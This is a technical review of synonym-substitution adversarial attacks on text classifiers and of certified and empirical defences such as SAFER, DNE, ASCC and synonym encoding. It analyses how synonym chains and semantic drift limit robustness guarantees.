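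In its best result, GAversary reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier attack, BAE, reduced it to 27.6%. GAversary changed almost twice as many words as competing attacks, and its altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals, as measured by a program that compares sentences.

Singh and colleagues also describe a related genetic attack that takes the ten closest synonyms of each word, all within a distance of 0.5 from the original. Jia and colleagues took the same precaution. A ban on repeated changes would do little for GAversary, but a limit on distance from the original word would at least exclude its most distant candidates.

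### Bad synonyms at the first step

Even with one replacement per word, all measured from the original, some replacements are poor. Jia and colleagues published randomly chosen examples of reviews on which their attack succeeded. These come from an ordinarily trained convolutional network:

| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| the worst writing | the toughest writing |
| bad cliched writing | wicked corny writing |
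| badly written | desperately written |
| can't get past | can't get last |
| marred by the songs | tempered by the songs |
| it was incredible how | it was unthinkable how |

None of these errors can come from replacing a word more than once, because the rules forbid it. Several are sense switches. "Worst" and "toughest" can both describe a difficult year, and "past" and "last" can both describe the week that has just ended, but the words in each pair are not interchangeable in these sentences. A word in a text has a particular sense, so a synonym for any other sense is wrong at the first replacement.

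Other replacements change the attitude a review expresses. Songs that mar a film make it worse, but the replacement, "tempered", is neutral and can even suggest an improvement. "Incredible" was praise in the original review, but its replacement, "unthinkable", usually describes something terrible. Counter-fitting did not keep these word pairs apart.

These examples probably make the substitution sets look worse than they are, because they come only from successful attacks, and the attack searches for replacements that change the classifier's label. One-step replacements can also be very good. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "perfect performance" to "spotless performance" switches a classifier's label from positive to negative.

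Jia and colleagues cite the human study by Alzantot and colleagues as evidence that the substitutions preserve the label, but this evidence is weaker than it might seem. The volunteers read reviews with at most 20% of their words changed, whereas a certificate from Jia and colleagues covers every combination in the sets, including reviews in which every word that has a neighbour is replaced. A review could lose its meaning even if each replacement might be acceptable by itself. If the volunteers' reviews contained words that had been replaced more than once, the new sets should be better in that respect, but nobody knows how many such words there were.

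Ratings of whole reviews can't separate these causes. A better study would show people a sentence and a copy with one word replaced, ask whether the two mean the same thing, and compare replacements from one, two and three steps away. The one-step ratings would measure how good the synonyms are, and any further decline at two and three steps would measure drift. Raters would need to judge meaning and not just sentiment, because "can't get last" makes no sense but doesn't turn a bad review into a good one.

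## Defences that train on synonyms of synonyms

An attacker who may replace each word only once is limited to that word's direct synonyms. Two defences from 2020 assume this limit but also train on more distant words. Both classify a text by combining the results for many randomly altered copies of it, and the more distant words help make the copies of an attacked text similar to those of the original.

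### Voting on random replacements

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a way to certify large language models such as BERT. In a deep network, the ranges that interval bound propagation computes become too wide to be useful. SAFER needs only the labels that a classifier outputs, so it works with any model.

One defence uses randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition. A program makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy at random, runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. If an attack only slightly changes which copies are likely, a label with a large enough majority will remain the most common.

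Each word has two sets. Its substitution set contains the words an attacker may replace it with, which are those with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8 in counter-fitted vectors. (For vectors of length one, this is a distance of at most about 0.63, so the limit is looser than the genetic attack's 0.5.) Its sampling set contains the words the program draws from at random.

Only the sampling set follows synonym chains. Ye and colleagues take the connected component that contains the word and keep the K members most similar to it (K = 100 by default), or the whole component if it is smaller. Every word in the set is equally likely to be chosen, so a word with a full set of 100 stays the same in only one copy out of a hundred. They also train the classifier on texts altered in this way.

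### Why the sampling sets must overlap

If an attacker changes "good" to "decent", the program draws from the sampling set of "decent". A certificate has to predict the result of the vote on the changed text from the vote on the original, which is possible only if the two votes use mostly the same copies.

Suppose the text is just the word "good", and the two sampling sets contain 100 words each and share 99. Each shared word has a probability of 1/100 in both votes. The one word that differs accounts for only 1% of the draws, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 0.01.

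The overlap q of a word x is the smallest such share over all the replacements x′ in its substitution set. If P(x) is the sampling set of x, then

q = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

The program draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change all n words of a text, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

b = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In the worst case, the leading label loses b and the runner-up gains b, so the certificate requires the leading label to be ahead by more than 2b.

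For 20 words with an overlap of 0.99 each, the product is 0.818 and b is 0.182. The leading label must be ahead by more than 0.364, which with two labels means more than 68.2% of the vote. The program estimates the vote from 5,000 random copies, so keeping the risk of a false certificate at 1% adds about 0.046 to the required lead and raises the required share to about 70.5%.

The theorem also requires a word and its synonyms to have sampling sets of equal size. Suppose the set for "good" had 100 words and the set for "decent" had the same 100 plus another 100. The formula would give "good" an overlap of 1 and predict no change, but half the draws for "decent" would be words that are never drawn for "good".

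Connectivity solves this problem, because two synonyms always belong to the same component. If the component has at least K words, both sampling sets contain exactly K. If it has fewer, both sets are the whole component, so their overlap is 1.

One-hop neighbours offer neither advantage. Suppose the words superb, good, decent, passable, mediocre and poor are each linked only to the next. Counting the word itself, the one-hop set for "superb" has two words and the set for "good" has three. The sets for "good" and "decent" each have three words but share only two, an overlap of 2/3. If a text has just two such words, b is 5/9 and the required lead is more than 1, which no vote can reach. If the sampling set is the whole component, the overlap is 1 and b is zero, but the program then changes "superb" to "poor" as often as to "good".

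Taking the K nearest words from the entire vocabulary would also produce sets of equal size, but staying within the component protects words with few or no synonyms. A film title with no synonyms always stays the same, whereas its 100 nearest words in the entire vocabulary would include 99 other words.

Long texts need very high overlaps. At an overlap of 0.99 per word, b passes 0.5 at the 69th word, and no lead is large enough for a certificate. With K = 100, overlaps come in steps of 0.01, so a certified review can contain at most 68 words that have a synonym with a different sampling set. IMDB film reviews average more than 200 words, so most words in a typical certified review must have had no synonyms, or only synonyms with the same sampling set.

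Ye and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved using the vote shares alone. To certify more texts without further information about the classifier, they have to increase either the leads or the overlaps.

### What the distant words cost

Increasing K raises the overlap but admits words that are less similar to the original. Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off with a convolutional network on 1,250 IMDB reviews:

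| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

The gap, which is the share of reviews that the smoothed classifier labels correctly but can't certify, shrinks steadily as K grows. Accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changes up to K = 100 and then falls, and at K = 1,000 it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Certified accuracy is about the same at K = 20, where the sampling sets overlap too little, as at K = 1,000, where the classifier gets too many reviews wrong. The best value of K isn't certain, since K = 100 beats K = 250 by only about 15 reviews.

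Semantic drift can't make these certificates false, because they cover one-hop substitutions whatever the value of K. If "poor" enters the sampling set of "superb", it affects the random copies and the training data, which lowers accuracy. If K exceeds the size of every component, all connected words have the same sampling set, which has much the same effect as giving them a shared code.

K also limits the number of words, not their distance from the original. The hundredth word may still be a fair substitute in a crowded part of the vector space, but it may have little to do with the original in a sparse part of a large component.

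On the same substitution sets, interval bound propagation certified 79.74% of the IMDB reviews, slightly fewer than SAFER's 81.16%. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, interval bound propagation certified 14.00% and SAFER certified 24.92%. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.35% on IMDB.

### The objection that unrelated words become connected

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, object that SAFER's random replacements connect "many semantically unrelated words". They argue that this makes it harder for the classifier to tell texts apart, and report that SAFER gained some robustness only with a drop in accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

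Their alternative, CISS, adds noise to vectors instead of words. A small network first turns the text into a vector, and interval bound propagation computes how far the allowed substitutions could move it. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector before BERT classifies the result. The noise around two nearby vectors overlaps without a synonym graph, so CISS doesn't need distant words. The certificate holds if the classifier's lead under this noise is large enough for the distance the substitutions could move the vector.

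| Method | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 76.45% |

The objection is partly right. In SAFER's own results, distant words do serious damage at K = 1,000, but raising K from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.38 percentage points. CISS also differs from SAFER in its network and training, and Zhao and colleagues did not test connectivity separately. They used the substitution sets of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's, and required 99.9% confidence. These conditions probably explain much of the difference between the 69.20% they report for SAFER with BERT and the 87.35% in the original paper.

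Random replacement is far more harmful when the new words need not resemble the old ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports tests of a classifier for prompts that combine text and images. Random replacements throughout the text lowered its accuracy from 100% to 32% at a corruption rate of 25%, and to 4% at 50%. When only words appended to the prompt could be replaced, accuracy at the 50% rate was still 89%. SAFER at K = 100 replaces nearly every word that has a full sampling set and still classifies 88% of reviews correctly, so ranking the connected words by similarity evidently removes most of the harm.

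### A second hop in the training data

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, mix word vectors instead of replacing words. Their method, DNE, uses the convex hull of a set of vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The hull of two vectors is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

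To classify a text, DNE replaces each word's vector with a random point in the hull of the word and its eight nearest neighbours. It repeats this 16 times and combines the classifier's scores. Each point is a weighted average of the nine words' vectors, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. When α is small, most points lie close to a single word, and as it grows they move towards the average of all nine words.

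If an attacker changes "superb" to "good", DNE draws points from the hull around "good", which may include "decent", a two-hop neighbour of "superb". Training the classifier only on the one-hop hull of "superb" would leave out many of these points. Zhou and colleagues therefore train it on a larger hull, formed by the word and all its one-hop and two-hop neighbours. The first hop accounts for the attacker's replacement, and the second for DNE's random change.

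With eight neighbours per word, the larger hull can involve up to 73 words. If each neighbour is at most 0.5 away, all of these words and their mixtures lie within 1.0 of the original word, which excludes antonyms that counter-fitting has pushed to right angles with it. The hull can still include words with smaller differences in attitude. If "slim" is a neighbour of "thin" and "thin" of "skinny", training on "skinny" would include points near "slim", and the classifier would learn to give the insult and the compliment the same label.

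Zhou and colleagues expected the larger hull to lower accuracy somewhat on unaltered texts, so they gave two-hop words a lower expected weight than one-hop words. The ratio of two-hop to one-hop weight, λ, is at most 0.5. Two-hop words may still carry most of the total weight because there are so many of them. If λ applies to each word separately and all 73 words are different, two-hop words carry about 78% of the total weight at λ = 0.5, 42% at λ = 0.1 and 12% at λ = 0.02.

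The next table shows accuracy on IMDB for several settings. The attack is the genetic attack without its language-model check, which would have removed an average of 65% of the candidate words.

| α | λ | Unaltered reviews | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 77.8% |
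| 1.0 | 0.5 | 81.6% | 78.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger λ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on unaltered reviews. This holds for the attack in the table, but under two other attacks, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 at α = 1.0 lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.8 points. Beyond a certain weight, the two-hop words seem to reduce robustness.

At test time, DNE goes back to the one-hop hull. Using two hops would recreate the original problem, because the points drawn around an attacked word could then be three hops from the word it replaced, outside the region covered in training.

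### How much the second hop contributes

Zhou and colleagues removed one part of DNE at a time and tested each version on IMDB. The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, starting with the most influential words.

| Version | Unaltered | PWWS | Genetic, with language model | Genetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| One-hop training only | 86.1% | 67.2% | 55.4% | 30.4% |
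| No search for worst points in training | 87.8% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 40.8% |
| No joint updates of synonyms' vectors | 86.2% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| One random sample at test time | 85.8% | 79.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% |

The second hop matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy under the strongest attack by 45 points but barely changes accuracy on unaltered reviews. But every version in the table still moves the word vectors at random when it classifies a text. The result therefore shows that DNE needs two-hop training because of its own random changes, but not that other defences would benefit from it.

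The comparison with other defences points the same way. These are the results for an LSTM on IMDB:

| Training | Unaltered | Genetic attack, without language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 32.0% |
| Interval bound propagation | 76.8% | 64.3% |
| Random one-hop replacement | 89.7% | 8.1% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 77.2% |

Random one-hop replacement, which is close to SAFER without its connected components, offers almost no protection. DNE did not always lead by this much. On a bag-of-words network, adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, also reached 77.2%.

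DNE does not provide certificates. The overlap between hulls plays much the same role as the overlap between SAFER's sampling sets, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive a bound from it. The 77.2% is only DNE's accuracy under one attack. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) accordingly classifies DNE as an empirical defence and SAFER as a certified one.

Li and colleagues also tested defenders that don't know the attacker's synonyms. On news articles sorted by topic, SAFER's accuracy under the TextFooler attack fell from 46.6% to 31.8%, and DNE's fell from 44.9% to 28.7%. They attribute the drop to the different synonyms, but they took the attacker's synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' from ordinary ones, in which "cheaper" is a close neighbour of "expensive". Some of the drop may therefore come from worse synonyms and not just unfamiliar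 ones, although opposites should matter less for news topics than for film reviews.

Randomised defences can also look stronger than they are. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the classifier's scores and 78.6% when it counted votes for each label instead. According to Li and colleagues, this kind of attack searches for words that gradually lower the score of the correct label, and voting gives it little feedback to guide that search. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well a particular attack searches.

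### The case for the smallest hull

The opposite approach is to train on as small a region as possible. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) set three requirements for the region around a word. It should contain every allowed substitution, contain as little else as possible, and be convex and continuous so that a program can search it efficiently for the worst point. The convex hull of the allowed substitutions meets all three because it is the smallest convex region that contains them.

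Interval bound propagation uses a box, which is much larger than the hull. If the vectors of two words differ in all 300 coordinates, their hull is a line segment, but the box around them has 2³⁰⁰ corners, only two of which are words. Dong and colleagues argue that such extra space produces needlessly complicated alterations, which stop a classifier from learning useful information.

Even the smallest hull consists mostly of points that match no word. When ASCC searches for the worst point, it therefore penalises mixtures that spread their weight over many words, which keeps the training points close to real substitutions. In one experiment, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, and accuracy on unaltered texts from 80.6% to 82.2%.

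This need not contradict DNE's results, because the two methods give the classifier different inputs at test time. ASCC classifies the text unchanged, so an attacked word is always a corner of the hull used in training. DNE moves the word's vector again after the attack, so it has to allow for that extra step.

| Defence | Attacker's words | Words in training | Random changes at test time | Certificate |
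|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | One hop | One hop | None | Yes |
| SAFER | One hop | K most similar in the component | Same as in training | Yes, with a 1% risk of error |
| DNE | One hop | One and two hops | One hop from the current word | No |
| ASCC | One hop | One hop | None | No |

It isn't clear which hull works better in practice. Under the genetic attack with a language model, DNE scored 80.5% with an LSTM and 81.2% with a convolutional network, while ASCC scored 79.0% and 78.2%. The two papers' tests look comparable because both report the same figures for interval bound propagation under this attack, 64.7% and 75.0%. DNE did slightly better, but it also combines 16 random samples, which by itself added 7 points in the earlier experiment.

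### Certified methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have not extended their guarantees to synonyms of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use the familiar eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They train a network to keep its first derivatives small, so that its output changes little when a word vector moves. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, keep the same sets and also limit the second derivatives. If δⱼ is the change in input coordinate j, an output can change by at most

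Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where Mⱼ and Tⱼₖ are upper limits on the first and second derivatives. This formula also shows why a guarantee over two hops would be expensive. If the second hop doubled every δ, the first sum would double and the second would quadruple.

Both papers call their results certified robust accuracy, but their tables report accuracy under particular attacks. The highest figure in the later paper, 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers, is also a share of only the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network classifies 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so it still classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 67.3% listed for the earlier method matches the figure in the 2025 paper, which appears to count all texts. If both figures counted all texts, the earlier method would score higher.

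In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply randomised smoothing to large language models and try to remove the random copies whose meaning has drifted. Their program hides some words and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet or words with similar vectors. It then groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. This assumes that copies with the right meaning cluster together while the others scatter. The assumption might fail if one ambiguous word gives many copies the same wrong meaning.

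CluCERT certifies a number of changed words, d, whatever they change to. As with SAFER, the lead has to exceed twice a bound, which here is γ × Δ. Δ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 for how reliably the filled gaps preserve the meaning. If 2 of 20 words have changed and 2 words stay visible, Δ is about 0.195. With γ = 1, the required lead is about 0.39.

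This argument seems to have a gap. It treats the filled-in words as depending only on the visible text, but a program needs the hidden word to look up its synonyms. If an attacker has changed that word, the two texts may get different replacements even when the changed word is hidden. SAFER's theorem accounts for this by measuring the overlap of the two sampling sets.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids synonyms by deleting words at random. If two texts differ in one word and the program deletes that word, the remaining texts are identical. At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, the chance that every changed word is deleted is 90% for one word and 53% (0.9⁶) for six. With seven changed words, the chance falls below half and a certificate is impossible. *AdaptDel* adjusts the rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words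 and still be classified correctly.

Huang and colleagues point out that the random changes only have to make nearby texts produce similar copies, and don't have to resemble the edits that a certificate covers. SAFER also relies on this when it draws from distant words to certify one-hop substitutions. Deletion makes the copies similar without adding unrelated words, but its certificate covers only a limited number of edits, whereas SAFER's allows an attacker to change every word.

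AdaptDel's certificate also covers replacement by any word, including an antonym. A long review with plenty of other praise should keep its label if "bad" replaces "good" once, but the label should change if "a good film" becomes "a bad film".

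## Treating every connected word as the same word

One defence seems much simpler than voting or convex hulls. It gives every word a code, with synonyms sharing the same code, and the classifier receives only the codes. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input, so its output can't change either. This guarantee needs no bounds or random copies, and it holds for any classifier.

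Giving synonyms the same code would work well if they were absolute synonyms, but nearly all listed synonyms are near-synonyms. In Hauer and Kondrak's example, if "charge" shares a code with "accusation" and with "cost", then "accusation" and "cost" share a code too. Sharing a code is transitive even when synonymy is not, so all the words in a connected component end up with a single code.

### 19,122 words with one code

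Jia and colleagues tested this shortcut on their vocabulary of 50,000 words by computing the transitive closure of their neighbour lists, which hold at most eight words each.

| Group | Words | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class | 19,122 | 38% |
| All smaller classes together | 6,489 | 13% |
| Words with no neighbours | 24,389 | 49% |

The largest class contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". It also contains three quarters of the words that have any neighbours. The neighbour lists hold at most about 205,000 links, but the closure makes 183 million pairs of words synonymous in this class alone.

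A classifier that received only these codes could still label some reviews correctly, but it would have to rely on the words that keep their own codes, which may include names and rare terms. Jia and colleagues had faced a similar problem. An attacker could not replace words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, so training for high certified accuracy would have pushed the network to base its labels on those words. They deleted the words from the reviews because a classifier that depends on them isn't robust in any useful sense. Using one code per component would create the same incentive to rely on the 24,389 words without neighbours.

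The count leaves out the language-model check, which would break some chains, but probably not many between adjectives like "good" and "bad".

### Why keeping antonyms apart did not help

Counter-fitting did not prevent this, partly because the antonym list that Mrkšić and colleagues used contains only a tiny share of the 2.9 billion possible pairs in their vocabulary of 76,427 words. Even a complete list would not have solved the problem.

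Suppose the antonym list contains "good" and "bad", and four links in the synonym list form a chain between them. The synonym penalties would all be zero only if the five words had the same vector, but then the antonym penalty would be 1. Ignoring the words' other links, the total penalty is lowest when "good" and "bad" are at right angles and the angle is divided evenly along the chain, at 22.5 degrees per link. Each link then has a penalty of 1 − cos 22.5°, or 0.076, and the total is only 0.30.

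If the vectors have length one, neighbouring words in this chain are 0.39 apart, under the usual limit of 0.5. So each pair of neighbours still counts as synonyms, even though counter-fitting has separated the two antonyms as far as it is supposed to. With three links, neighbours would be 0.52 apart, just over the limit.

Many of the links switch from one sense of a word to another, because each word has only one vector, however many senses it has. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, criticises word vectors for this and notes that the replacements often suit the wrong sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists thirty candidate replacements for "on" from counter-fitted vectors, and the first eight include "pertaining", "toward" and "dated". "On" can introduce a subject, as in "a book on birds",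 or a date, as in "a letter written on 5 May", so it connects words about subjects to words about dates.

### What robustness at every text would require

A more sophisticated classifier would have the same problem if it had to be robust on every possible text. Suppose that replacing a word with a neighbour never changes the label f of any text. Take a chain w₀, w₁, …, wₙ and a text T₀ that contains w₀, and let Tᵢ be the same text with wᵢ in that position.

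T₁ differs from T₀ by one allowed replacement, so the two have the same label. The condition also applies to T₁, so T₂ has the same label as T₁, and so on to the end of the chain:

f(T₀) = f(T₁) = … = f(Tₙ)

Replacing a word with any other member of its component therefore leaves the label unchanged. The same argument applies at every other position, so two texts of equal length must get the same label whenever their words in each position belong to the same component.

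Such a classifier can use only the component codes, whatever its internal design. In the graph that Jia and colleagues tested, it would have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. No classifier can be certified at every text and also tell these two apart.

The direction of a link doesn't matter here, although it did in Eckler's game. If "decent" is on the list for "good", the two texts must have the same label, even if "good" is not on the list for "decent".

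*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves a counterpart for classifiers that take real numbers as inputs. Any such classifier that uses more than one label is not robust at some input, however small the allowed change. The label must change somewhere on the line between two inputs with different labels, and the classifier is not robust at that point. Synonym graphs are less restrictive because they can have many components, and a classifier can treat each one differently. The problem remains for "good" and "bad" because they are in the same component.

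Two papers weaken the requirement. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an output for inputs that the classifier can't certify. A classifier of film reviews could then label "a superb film" positive and "a poor film" negative, and decline to label some of the texts between them. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead considers only inputs on which the leading label is ahead by some minimum amount. Raising the minimum makes the guarantee easier to achieve but limits it to fewer inputs.

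### Why certificates for test texts are still possible

The certificates in the earlier sections apply to one text at a time. They don't require the altered texts to be robust as well, so the argument above applies only to the first step.

How close can two certified texts with different labels be? Suppose "a good film" and "a bad film" both hold certificates, and all links run both ways:

- If "good" and "bad" were one link apart, each text would be an allowed version of the other, so both would need both labels.
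- If they were two links apart, the text with the middle word would be an allowed version of both and would need both labels.
- If they are three links apart, the word next to "good" can go with "good" and the word next to "bad" can go with "bad".

So three links are enough. The texts with the two middle words can't be certified, because each is an allowed version of the other and they have different labels. For longer texts, at least one position must contain words that are three or more links apart or not connected.

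The WordNet chain from "good" to "bad" leaves a little room for certifying both texts. A classifier certified on both would have to treat "sound" like "good" and "big" like "bad", but it could treat "heavy" like either one. If a thesaurus linked the opposites in two steps, certifying both texts would be impossible.

Jia and colleagues' 74.2% certified accuracy is therefore consistent with their count of 19,122 connected words, because texts without certificates can lie between the certified reviews. SAFER also avoids the problem because it uses components only to choose its random replacements.

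### The Synonym Encoding Method

Wang and colleagues proposed a less drastic kind of code in 2019, in the paper that introduced the IGA attack, and revised it in 2021. Their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) gives codes to clusters of neighbours and doesn't deliberately merge whole components. The program goes through the dictionary one word at a time and skips any word that already has a code. For every other word, it takes three steps:

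1. It looks up the word's ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5.
2. If any of them already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
3. It gives the same code to all the neighbours that don't have one yet.

The program then replaces every word in the training and test texts with its code, and the classifier trains in the ordinary way.

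A code can still travel along a chain. Take the six words from the earlier example, superb, good, decent, passable, mediocre and poor, each 0.4 from the next. With a limit of 0.5, only adjacent words are neighbours. If the program goes through them in that order, this happens:

| Word | Step | Words that receive the code "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| superb | No neighbour has a code | superb, good |
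| good | Skipped | – |
| decent | Takes the code of "good" | decent, passable |
| passable | Skipped | – |
| mediocre | Takes the code of "passable" | mediocre, poor |
| poor | Skipped | – |

All six words end up with the same code, even though the program searched no further than 0.5 from any word. The classifier therefore receives "a poor film" as "a superb film".

Now suppose that "good" and "poor" come first. "Good" passes its code to "superb" and "decent", and "poor" passes its code to "mediocre". "Passable" comes last and could join either group, because it is equally close to "decent" and "mediocre". "Good" and "poor" now have different codes, but so do two neighbours. If "passable" joins the group of "good", an attacker can change the code by replacing "passable" with "mediocre". No order avoids both problems, because either the whole component shares one code or some pair of neighbours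 has different codes.

In the revised version, the program starts with the most frequent words. Wang and colleagues compared this with random orders on film reviews. Classifiers were much less robust with a completely random order, though still more robust than with adversarial training. Robustness rose quickly as more of the frequent words were put first. Ordering about 5,000 words by frequency was enough for the smaller networks, and 400 for BERT.

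The toy example suggests why. If neither a word nor any of its neighbours has a code when the program reaches that word, the program gives them all the same code, so replacing the word with any neighbour doesn't change the classifier's input. Starting with frequent words protects many of the most common words in reviews this way, and gives common opposites a better chance of starting separate clusters.

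### How well SEM works

The next table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews. Wang and colleagues did not report a result for IGA on BERT.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | PWWS | Genetic attack | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Standard | 88.7% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional | SEM | 86.8% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 65.1% |
| LSTM | Standard | 87.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| LSTM | SEM | 86.8% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 71.2% |
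| BERT | Standard | 92.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% | – |
| BERT | SEM | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% | – |

SEM lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than three percentage points, so its codes must preserve most of the difference between praise and criticism. On the convolutional network, interval bound propagation was about as robust as SEM to PWWS and the genetic attack, but it labelled only 78.6% of unaltered reviews correctly. Unlike SEM, it also provides certificates of robustness.

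IGA lowered SEM's accuracy by about six points more than the older genetic attack did, perhaps because repeated replacements give it more chances to cross from one cluster into another.

A later test was less favourable to SEM than the BERT result, which looks almost perfect. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports 89.9% for SEM with BERT on unaltered IMDB reviews, but only 72.3% under PWWS and 70.5% under the genetic attack. On this dataset SEM still did better than ASCC, which scored about 65% under both attacks, but ASCC did better on questions from Yahoo! Answers.

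The gap of 17 to 19 points may come from the choice of synonyms. Wang and colleagues define synonyms in the same way for the attackers and the encoder, so many of the attackers' replacements would have had the same code as the original word. An attacker with a different synonym list would find more replacements that change the code. Bouri and Saoud similarly complain that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

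Wang and colleagues also varied the distance limit from 0 to 1.2. Accuracy under attack peaked at 0.5 and then fell, which they attribute to "semantic drifts". A higher limit puts more pairs of synonyms under one code, but it also lets in words that aren't synonyms.

They tested whether shared codes erase distinctions between words, but the test is weak. They replaced 10% of the words in news articles with random dictionary words, and the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell by only 2.4%. The network was sorting the articles by topic, and an article about a good football match is still about sport if "bad" replaces "good". The small losses in accuracy on unaltered film reviews are better evidence. But according to the 2021 survey, the published examples of SEM's clusters point to problems with them.

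### Codes for misspelled words

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses shared codes to defend against typing errors. The attacker may make one error in each word by inserting, deleting or changing a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under these rules.

They describe two conflicting goals. *Stability* means that all the altered versions of a sentence share one code or a few codes. *Fidelity* means that the codes preserve enough information for a classifier to be accurate. A single code for all words would be perfectly stable but useless, while a separate code for each word would preserve everything but offer little protection.

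The graph contains 100,000 common words, with an edge between any two that can produce the same misspelling. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". "At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, but a chain of other words connects them. Giving all the words in a connected component the same code maximizes stability.

The alternative is *agglomerative clustering*, which starts with a separate cluster for each word and merges clusters step by step. At each step, the program makes the merger that most increases

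γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

and it stops when no merger would help. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. Both scores are negative sums over all words, weighted by how often each word occurs:

- For stability, each word contributes the number of different codes that its misspellings could receive.
- For fidelity, each word contributes the squared distance between its own vector and the average vector of its cluster. The vectors here carry no meaning. Each has a 1 in the word's own position and zeros elsewhere, and frequent words count for more in the average.

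For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the loss of fidelity is 2pq/(p + q). If each word makes up 1% of all text, the loss is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the loss is about 0.0002. Merging a rare word with a common one therefore loses little fidelity, because a classifier will treat their shared code much like the common word and make mistakes mainly on the few sentences that contain the rare one.

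This is why the program can separate "at" from "about". Both words are common, so a shared code would lose the difference between them in many sentences. With separate codes, misspellings of "abet" can receive more than one code, but this matters less because "abet" is rare.

### Components against smaller clusters

A sentence has so few possible encodings that Jones and colleagues can usually run the classifier on all of them. This gives the exact worst-case accuracy rather than a lower bound. The figures below are averages over six language tasks, with BERT as the classifier. The "limited search" tries only some of the possible errors.

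| System | Unaltered | Limited search | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| One code per component | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Splitting the components raised accuracy on unaltered text by 3.4 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.3. On one of the six tasks, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, worst-case accuracy fell slightly. The smaller clusters let the classifier distinguish more words, but they also give an attacker more ways to change a sentence's encoding. The share of test sentences whose encoding stayed the same in every altered version fell from 62% with components to 46% with the smaller clusters.

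Jones and colleagues also varied γ on film reviews. Accuracy on unaltered text rose with γ, but so did the gap between that and worst-case accuracy, so worst-case accuracy rose at first and then fell. Wang and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied SEM's distance limit, although the best value will depend on the graph and the task.

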